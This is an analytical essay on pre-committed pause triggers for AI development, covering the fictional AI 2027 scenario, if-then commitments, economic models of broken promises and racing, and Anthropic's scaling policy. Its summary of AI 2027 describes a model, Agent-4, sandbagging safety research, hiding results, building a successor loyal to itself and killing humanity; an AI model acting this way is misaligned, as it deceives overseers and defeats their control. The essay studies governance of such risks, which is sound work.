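# Pre-committed pause triggers and discretionary judgment in AI crisis decisions

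## What a pause trigger is and why it matters for takeover scenarios

A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which an AI developer commits to stop training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it. Most triggers refer to a capability threshold, a level of ability such as being able to talk an amateur through making a biological weapon. AI companies began publishing such conditions in 2023, in policies called frontier safety frameworks, and governments have since taken up the idea. Without a trigger, the people in charge have discretion to decide when the moment comes, using whatever evidence they have.

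The distinction matters to people who write AI takeover scenarios, which are stories, often dated month by month, of how AI systems could gain a degree of control over the world that humans could not reverse. The AI systems start out in data centers that people own, doing work that people assign, and for a long while those people could switch them off. So either nobody notices anything wrong, or somebody notices and the work continues anyway. Many scenarios include the second case and therefore have a decision point, where a person or committee that has seen a warning must choose whether to continue, and the choice changes what happens next. The writer has to guess what a handful of people would do under pressure, and trend lines don't help much with that. A pause trigger seems to let the writer avoid guessing.

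### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional US company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 and making about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 does better on some safety research tasks when noise is added to its internal workings, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Any one of these results could be a false alarm. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to its predecessor, but a Chinese rival is two months behind and the company's leaders hesitate. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee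 of company and government representatives to decide whether to shelve the model.

At this point *AI 2027* splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves it. The AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but cuts the shared memory its copies use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until their stories contradict each other. The company shuts Agent-4 down only when the researchers work out that it has been hiding its results. Humans stay in control, although in practice that means a small committee whose wishes the later superintelligence serves.

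The two endings of *AI 2027* split at a vote by ten invented committee members, and two of them changing sides would turn one result into the other. The evidence and the rival are the same in both branches. The slowdown ending attributes its vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both existed before the split. Anyone using the scenario as a forecast therefore has to judge how these ten people would vote. According to the scenario's summary, the officials deciding stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then returned to the same starting point to write a more hopeful one. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, though they think slowing down was the better choice.

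AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reopens the question of whether OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Such an agreement would settle part of the question before any crisis.

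The original story also includes advance promises, but they have little effect. In August 2027, government and company officials agree to have a system for emergency shutdown of any data center where someone detects something suspicious. A month later, researchers detect something very suspicious, and everyone meets to discuss it. OpenBrain had also promised to share models with the UK's AISI, a government testing body, before deploying them. But it defined deployment as external release, so in May 2027 the British still don't know about the models it uses internally. Both promises are loose, so it is unclear whether a better-drafted one would have done more.

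### Capability X, safeguards Y

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, described what a better-drafted version would look like. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose AI model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place. If Y is not ready, the developer must delay deployment or development until it is, so a developer that gets Y ready in time never has to stop.

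In one case that Karnofsky worked through in detail, a model has capability X if its advice would give a person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. These figures are illustrative. Nobody can test for this capability directly by letting people try, so developers use substitute tests.

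Suppose a company starts testing a new model with cheap tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry. If the model does worse than a person working without a modern language model, it could hardly stand in for an expert adviser, and the company can carry on. If it does well, the company needs a harder test, in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the difficult steps of making a weapon but use a harmless substitute. One group has the model's help and the other doesn't. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice "limit evals". A model that passes them might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no practical test remains that could show this, so he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

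If the group with the model does far better, the next step is to check whether Y is in place. In the Carnegie Endowment example, Y has two parts. A determined user must reliably fail to get such advice out of the model, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to get hold of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a red team, whose job is to break the safeguards, tricks the model into helping, the company must not release it. If the company's security is also too weak, it must not even keep the model, which in practice means halting further training at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the level of concern. Developers may therefore leave a margin. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its frontier safety framework, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set a sixfold buffer below the level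 of concern.

Biological weapons are a misuse risk, so a trigger for a takeover scenario needs to be based on a different capability. Of the six candidates in Karnofsky's *Sketch*, the most directly relevant to *AI 2027* is the ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes a commitment under which companies watch for early warning signs now and pause if they see them, unless protective measures are in place. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic research 50 percent faster in early 2026, three times faster in January 2027 and ten times faster by June. A threshold at any of those levels would have raised the question of stopping months before there was an Oversight Committee. It would also have made it easier to decide to stop. The committee had to ask whether the evidence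 against Agent-4 was strong enough to justify stopping, and the evidence was circumstantial, which favored continuing. Under an if-then commitment, OpenBrain would have needed good evidence that its safeguards worked in order to continue, so inconclusive evidence would have favored stopping.

### Why not simply pause?

A simpler alternative to a conditional pause is to stop now. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the world would do this if it were up to him. (He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) But he worried that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might continue while others stopped, or a ban might cover large training runs while hardware and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would leap ahead once the ban ended. A conditional pause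 could attract people who think the danger is decades away or imaginary, because they would expect the condition to stay unmet and the commitment to require little of them beyond some testing.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that the strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models, and that companies and governments give up future value more willingly than value they already have. He also thought that anyone calling for a pause must have some idea when it should end, and might as well write that down as the condition for resuming.

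Both men wanted government regulation to follow the voluntary policies, though neither assumed it would. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, likewise said in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately. Much of the case for conditional pauses was that voluntary rules might help bring about effective regulation, and *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* defended them on that ground.

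Critics doubted that the conditions could be relied on. Some readers who replied to *RSPs are pauses done right* thought an honest condition for resuming would be that scientists understand how to build such systems safely, which nobody can yet measure with a test. Others predicted that the tests would miss something important, and sooner than people expected. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*. When *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* took up their proposal, one reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there. I can't answer that objection from the design of the commitment alone, because it concerns what people would do once they reached the brink.

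### Two views of what a trigger does to a scenario

On what might be called the substitution view, a scenario builder can replace the question "what would the leaders do?" with "is the trigger met?" The branch then depends on facts about the model and its safeguards, and a forecaster can put dates and probabilities on those. For this to work, outsiders must be able to check the condition, the halt must follow without a fresh decision, and the leaders must stand to lose more in reputation, law or money by breaking or rewriting the promise than they would lose by stopping. One reader of Hubinger's post sketched a possible rule that a modeler could treat as almost automatic: if a model scores above 20 on a named deception test, the company stops scaling until the model scores below 10 on another.

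On the relocation view, the leaders' judgment is still there and has moved. It now sits at five decision points between the first test and the halt:

1. Measuring the capability. Somebody chooses the tests and decides how hard to push the model. A model that looks harmless may do much better with other prompts, further training or more tools, and one that looks dangerous may have memorized similar tasks.
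2. Declaring the threshold met. Early thresholds turned on phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky himself thought left a lot of room for interpretation. There is also a motive to read them narrowly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute, reports Anthropic's own argument that costly consequences gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* would have ambiguous results count as a trigger, but somebody still has to call them ambiguous.
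3. Judging the safeguards adequate. "Reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" are standards on which reasonable people differ. In the race ending of *AI 2027* the leaders are easily convinced that their quick fixes worked.
4. Amending or excusing the rule. A company can rewrite its own policy, or use an escape clause that frees it when rivals are not bound, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended Anthropic's move away from "hard commitments".
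5. Carrying out the halt. Somebody has to say which work stops, and see that it does. OpenBrain's committee votes to slow down and Agent-4 keeps running for a while.

On this view, a scenario builder who writes "the trigger was met, so they stopped" has guessed the outcome of five choices. If each choice independently favored a halt four times out of five, a halt would follow about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Those figures are made up, and the choices are hardly independent. The same leaders may make most of them under the same pressure, which would raise the chance of a halt back towards four in five and make it depend on the leaders again. The two views can also both be partly right. For example, a rule might give the leaders no say in the measurement but still let them amend the rule.

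The most useful evidence comes from cases where test results pointed to a halt but leaders wanted to continue. Substitution gains support if companies stopped anyway, if outsiders could reliably predict a company's decision from its published rule and results, or if stopping rules in other fields had held against people with money and reputations at stake. Relocation gains support if companies with similar results made different decisions, if thresholds moved as models approached them, or if the halts that did happen had causes that no trigger covers.

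If a company has never paused, it is harder to tell whether its commitment affected its decisions. Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to have much of their effect through planning, by pushing companies to build safeguards before the dangerous capabilities that required them arrived. A commitment that did this perfectly would never produce a pause, and neither would an empty one. To tell them apart, one has to look for spending or release delays that the company would not otherwise have accepted. A pause that the leaders wanted anyway is also weak evidence that the commitment constrained them, even if they cite it when they announce the pause.

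## Theory: when a promise made in advance will be kept

A developer that promises to pause may have to keep that promise years later, when it has a stronger model, more investors and a closer rival. Economists have studied promises of this sort since the 1970s, mostly through central banks that promise low inflation, and in 2026 several economists built models of AI developers as well. These models show what a forecaster would need to know about a particular board to predict what it will do, but none of them can make that prediction.

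### Why leaders abandon plans they still agree with

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government may break a promise even without bad faith or a loss of nerve. In the simplest version of the model, the government chooses a policy and the public makes a decision in each of two periods. The public's decision in period 1 depends partly on what it expects the government to do in period 2. By period 2, that earlier decision can no longer be changed. A government that then picks the best available policy will take the decision as given, and so will ignore the fact that people made it in anticipation of the government's choice.

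In symbols, let S be how well society does, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, which respond to policy according to the functions X₁ and X₂. A government choosing afresh in period 2 sets

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance has an extra term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

This term is how much the expected policy changes the public's earlier decision, multiplied by how much that change matters. Unless the term is zero, the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency.

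One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are standing, it will be sensible to protect them, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Inflation works the same way in their model. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that is free to choose will therefore try to surprise people with higher inflation, but they will expect this, and the country ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment.

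The government in this story has good intentions and considers the whole future. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem was surprising because it arises even in a society of identical households, where there are no conflicting goals to explain it.

Some benefits of a pause commitment can arrive before any trigger is met. Researchers who care about safety join the company, legislators may hold off on regulation, and rivals may feel less need to hurry. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company already has those benefits, and breaking the promise will not undo them. The board then has to weigh only the safety gained by stopping against everything the company would lose by stopping. If the safety gain is larger, the board would stop even without a promise. If it is smaller, even a calm and far-sighted board could decide to continue,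 so a scenario writer doesn't need reckless characters to write a broken promise.

### What makes breaking a promise expensive

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options, because others will believe a threat or promise if carrying it out is the best option left to the person who made it. Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) gives the classic example of a general who commits his army to fight by destroying the bridge it could have used to flee.

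AI companies have few ways to make a promise impossible to reverse. The board that adopted a safety policy can usually amend it, much as a government can abolish a central bank that it created. Lohmann argues that such institutions hold anyway because breaking them has an "audience cost", meaning that somebody is watching who can and will punish the breach. She contrasts a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives with a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him. After the dinner, the two can disagree about what either of them promised.

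Audiences differ in their power to punish a broken promise and their ability to understand why it was broken. Voters can remove a government that devalues the currency, but most will not listen to an explanation of why it was justified. The specialists who followed the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, understood why it regularly missed its monetary targets and forgave it, but there were too few of them to swing an election. Lohmann thought the Bundesbank worked well because it had both kinds of audience, along with regional governments that closely guarded their power to appoint its council.

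Most close readers of frontier safety frameworks are researchers, employees, officials and specialist journalists. They can often tell a justified amendment from a self-serving one, but apart from employees who might leave, few of them can penalize a company for either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's revision of its policy in May 2025, when no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. A government enforcer helps only if the government will want to punish the breach when it happens. In *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Mihov and Sibert (2002) note that earlier economists objected to government enforcement because it merely moves the time-inconsistency problem from the central bank to the government.

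Whoever makes a promise also helps determine how serious the consequences of breaking it will be. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the consequences of reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. A developer that expects to want a way out will presumably write a loose policy, so the promises that are easiest to keep may come from the developers most worried about keeping them. Very strong commitments can also be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to bind themselves could prevent recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion and brinkmanship possible.

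### A worked example

Suppose a developer is writing its policy in a quiet year. It thinks that pausing at a certain threshold would bring a benefit of 15 and a loss of 10, so it promises to pause. (The numbers are illustrative, and the units could be billions of dollars or anything else the leaders care about.) When a model reaches the threshold, customers are waiting, the staff are exhausted, and the loss looks like 20. Breaking the promise now appears to leave the developer better off by 5.

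Alternatively, a less careful rival may really be about to take the lead. A pause would then do much less good, because the rival would soon build the same dangerous model anyway. If the pause has benefits of 3 and drawbacks of 15, breaking the promise gains 12.

| Situation | Value of pausing | Cost as leaders see it | Gain from breaking the promise | Choice if reneging costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
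| Planning in advance | 15 | 10 | −5 | Promises to pause |
| Trigger met, ordinary pressure | 15 | 20 | 5 | Pauses |
| Trigger met, rival about to overtake | 3 | 15 | 12 | Continues |

If the developer loses 8 by breaking the promise, it pauses under ordinary pressure and continues when the rival is about to overtake it. Any loss between 5 and 12 has the same effect. Below 5, the promise does not change the decision. Above 12, the developer pauses even when the rival is about to overtake it, although by its own original standards pausing then does more harm than good.

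Lohmann published the best-known model of such an escape clause in 1992. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a fixed loss to itself. In normal times, overruling is not worth the loss, and inflation stays low. When a large shock hits the economy, the government would be willing to accept the loss. The banker knows this and gives way just far enough that the government never overrules.

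Mihov and Sibert report that Lohmann's arrangement does better than either an independent banker who shares the public's preferences or a stricter independent banker. But the government must be able to set exactly both the banker's preferences and the penalty for overruling the banker, which they call implausible. The public must also believe that the government would step in during a real emergency and at no other time.

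Lohmann's result implies that an AI company's record of keeping its promises can be misleading. A safety committee that expects the board to overrule it in an emergency may soften its recommendation enough that the board has no need to overrule it. The company's record would then contain no broken promises, even though the board got most of what it wanted.

The example also shows how different kinds of promise compare. Suppose that when the trigger is met, a rival is truly about to overtake in one case in five, and judge every outcome by the developer's original standards. With no promise, the developer never pauses and so gains nothing. An unbreakable promise is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 12 = 1.6 on average. A promise with a penalty of 8 for breaking it is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. The best result, 4.0, comes when the audience forgives breaches in real emergencies and punishes all others.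 But if real emergencies made up more than about 29 percent of cases (5/17), an unbreakable promise would be worse than none. How rigid a pause commitment should be therefore depends a good deal on how often the developer expects a real emergency.

A scenario writer still has to estimate what the leaders want. If reneging costs 8, the developer pauses under ordinary pressure only when the pause appears to cost less than 23. If the writer thinks the apparent cost is equally likely to be anything from 15 to 31, the promise holds half the time. It holds a quarter of the time if reneging costs 4, and three quarters of the time if it costs 12. The writer can split the question of what the leaders would do into how costly the pause will look to them and how much breaking the promise will hurt them. The answers still depend on particular people under pressure, but these two questions may be easier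 to research, since a writer can look at contracts, fines, investors' expectations and what happened to other companies that broke their word.

### When only the developer knows how urgent things are

In the example, the developer and its audience could both tell an ordinary crisis from a real emergency, but often they can't. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the best way for people to bind themselves when they expect both to be tempted and to have useful private information.

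In this model of saving, a person divides an amount y between consumption now, c, and consumption later, k. Beforehand, the person wants to maximize the average of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the satisfaction from consuming now and later, and θ is how urgent spending turns out to be. When the moment comes, the person instead maximizes θU(c) + βW(k). Here β is at most 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. Only the person sees θ. The problem is to decide in advance which choices to rule out.

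If an outsider could observe and verify θ, a contract could state what to do in every case, and nobody would have to choose between commitment and flexibility. The difficulty arises when θ is private, because a tempted person with urgency θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with urgency θ/β. For example, the urgency might be either 0.8 or 1.2. If β is 0.9, a tempted person in the mild case acts as if the urgency were 0.89, still clearly below 1.2, so a rule can treat the two cases differently. If β is 0.6, that person acts as if the urgency were 1.33, which is higher than the urgency of the real emergency as judged in advance. Amador and colleagues found that it is then best to give up flexibility and allow the same choice in both cases.

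With a continuous range of urgencies, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. People may choose freely above the minimum, but no claim of urgency, however extreme, lets them save less. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* later corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can include a penalty that benefits nobody. The 8 that the developer loses when it breaks its promise for a good reason is a penalty of this kind.

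Amador and colleagues suggested applying their model to government budgets and pollution, and Halac and Yared extended the budget case to governments whose private circumstances persist from one year to the next. If we treat continued development as spending and restraint as saving, the model supports a modest floor of safeguards that the developer must always keep, with discretion above it. It gives less support to an escape clause that the developer can use by declaring an emergency, because a developer under strong temptation will think every crisis is an emergency, and may well be sincere.

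If only the developer sees its test results, it has the simpler option of never declaring the threshold met. In the worked example, suppose outsiders have a 25 percent chance of discovering that the threshold was met, in which case the developer loses the usual 8. Saying nothing then loses it 0.25 × 8 = 2 on average. Under ordinary pressure, pausing seems to leave it 5 worse off than carrying on freely, and breaking the promise openly leaves it 8 worse off. The penalty therefore leads the developer to hide the breach instead of committing it openly.

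To prevent this, outsiders would need a better than 62.5 percent (5/8) chance of discovering it, or the penalty would have to exceed 20. A penalty of 20 would also stop the developer from openly using the escape clause in a real emergency, where doing so gains it only 12. If the audience reliably forgave justified breaches, a developer in a real emergency would do better to declare it, since it would face no penalty. But a developer under ordinary pressure could then also claim an emergency, so the audience would need some way to check the claim.

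A team can stay silent without lying by running fewer tests, by no longer pushing the model once the results are tolerable, or by calling a borderline result inconclusive. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had an incentive of this kind. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers announced that their new models had set off early warnings, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold. Developers have less to lose by admitting this when the consequence is extra safeguards than when it is a halt, so these announcements are only weak evidence of what the same companies would do if they had to stop.

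More precise wording would leave less room for silence. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed the choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or an agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

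Capability thresholds are rare and varied, so on Kaplow's reasoning it would take less work to write them as standards. But a company that interprets its own safety policy has no judge, so a standard lets the interested party decide what the words mean. Mihov and Sibert saw the same weakness in monetary escape clauses. Britain's Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions in "extreme economic circumstances". People are unlikely to agree on what those are, so an opportunistic government could step in when things are merely difficult. A numerical trigger, such as a given score on a named test, avoids the argument over words. But it can become useless once models saturate the test or learn to recognize it, and then somebody has to decide whether to replace it.

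### What the rival does

In the models that economists wrote about AI developers in 2026, a developer's rival also makes choices, and whether the developer keeps its promise depends on what it expects the rival to do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at a constant speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the race ends no later than the point where the extra risk of advancing would outweigh a firm's extra profit if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer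 to stop too.

This reasoning fails when each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, because there are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is reckless and will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm more reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

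*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Danger arises only while the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold. Safety research raises this threshold at a steady speed g, while a firm at full speed advances at 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on an "effective hazard", a summary of how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold onwards. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is.

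When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, racing and slowing down are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.9. If a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race regardless, it races too, because racing earns it 0.3448 and slowing down earns it 0.3396. If it expects the rival to catch up and then slow down as well, it slows down. The profits and the danger are the same in both cases, and only the leader's expectations differ. A forecaster who knew every payoff would still not know which outcome to predict. The situation in *AI 2027* is similar, since its two branches also start from the same facts.

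Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to keep. Suppose a firm deploys each new model after a delay, and its rival learns about the model only then. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the delay and keep it, even if the rival starts racing once it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is moderate, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR see their internal models, since this would shorten the delay.

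Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary promises. Gan considers three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Three labs bound by a common rule would accept an extra month of delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing on its own would need a reduction of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds and because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize. A voluntary pledge to go at the common pace would therefore not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

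In Gan's example, racing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. Each lab also chooses one constant pace, so it cannot later punish a rival for breaking a pledge. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and the threat of a renewed race can help keep them to a safe pace. Whether a voluntary pledge can hold seems to depend largely on whether developers can see what their rivals are doing and respond in time.

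A promise that holds at first may also stop holding later, without anyone changing their mind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay for monitoring to catch a secret restart. The agreement can last as long as the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up increasingly quickly. Catching up with the leading country would take 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six months two years later. In Gan's example, the agreement stops holding after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause by the United States and China, would have to last five years.

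Finally, developers may be unable to keep a promise even if they want to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Without protection, the last model in the scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes at least 17.2 of the 30 available months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumed, no plan can satisfy both promises, and the regulator has to decide which one to break. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so any policy that promises both to stop until the safeguards are ready and not to fall far behind runs the same risk.

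### The arithmetic of five decision points

On the relocation view, a halt happens only if the decision at each of the five points favors halting. If each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the halt happens 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The 0.9 is illustrative, like the probabilities in the worked example.

But 0.9 may be an average of very different situations. Suppose that 80 percent of cases are calm and each step holds with probability 0.98, while in the other 20 percent the leaders are under pressure and each step holds with probability 0.5. The halt then happens 90 percent of the time in calm cases (0.98⁵) and 3 percent of the time under pressure (0.5⁵), or 73 percent of the time overall.

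Pause commitments usually work across the overall record, but that record badly overstates their chance of working in a takeover scenario, where a rival is close behind and a valuable model is at stake. Averaging the steps first doesn't solve the problem. The average step holds with probability 0.884, so five independent steps at that rate would all hold 54 percent of the time, which is too low for the record as a whole and far too high for a crisis.

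The 3 percent figure depends on the five steps remaining independent under pressure. If the same few leaders control all five, it could be as high as 50 percent.

Moving steps from the leaders to outsiders helps, but the first few moves add little. If an outside body handled one of the five steps and got it right 98 percent of the time even in a crisis, the chance of a halt under pressure would rise from 3 to about 6 percent. If outsiders handled four of the five steps equally well, the chance would rise to 46 percent, just below the 50 percent chance that the leaders get the last step right.

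## What the written rules leave to judgment, in company policies and in law

Company policies and laws usually name who controls each step towards a halt, so a scenario writer can look this up. Under most of them, the company that would have to stop also runs the tests, decides whether the threshold has been met, judges its own safeguards and can amend the rule. So far, governments have mainly added requirements for companies to publish and report.

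### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, by GovAI's count. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and the policy's web page, updated on December 2, still lists it as the current version.

A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each of four capability thresholds, what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic will argue for the industry-wide recommendations and use them in its own planning, but it does not commit to following them even if its rivals don't.

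Anthropic's own plans can differ a lot from its recommendations for the industry. One threshold concerns models that could help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry go much further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security close to RAND's Level 4, a standard meant to keep out state-backed thieves. Anthropic's own plan would not require it to stop if it had such a model and its security fell short of Level 4.

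Two of the thresholds matter for takeover scenarios. One, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would easily qualify. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to publish a report describing the models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. The company also expects to meet the stricter industry standard, but does not guarantee it.

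The other relevant threshold is automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9²).

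In that example, if computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times more efficient in a year. They normally become three times more efficient each year, so algorithmic research has to run at triple its usual speed (3³ = 27). At OpenBrain's 50 percent speed-up in early 2026, the combined yearly gain from computing power and algorithms would be only about 16-fold (3 × 3^1.5). OpenBrain reaches triple speed in January 2027, about eight months before its researchers find the evidence against Agent-4, so the threshold could come early enough to matter in a scenario like *AI 2027*.

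But Anthropic also has to decide how fast progress would have been without AI, whether automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and whether the trend suggests that progress will speed up further. The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without such help. Suppose that computing power stops growing while AI doubles the speed of algorithmic research. Algorithms then improve ninefold in a year instead of the threefold expected without AI. But this only matches the old overall pace, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic confirmed this reading in July, when it wrote that steady or slowing progress would not count even if AI was making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

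If Anthropic declares the threshold met, the policy requires it to pursue unconventional security research, keep logs of all critical development work and search them for problems, test its models' alignment, and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Many of these tasks come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on and does not regard as hard commitments.

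The goals can still change what the company does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, after building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and comparing it with the results of its public bug bounties. This is the sort of planning effect that Karnofsky hoped for. A forecaster can learn something from it about how prepared the company will be at a threshold, but little about whether the company would stop there if it were unprepared.

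### Who approves a decision to continue

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The company's specialists draft the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The officer also makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

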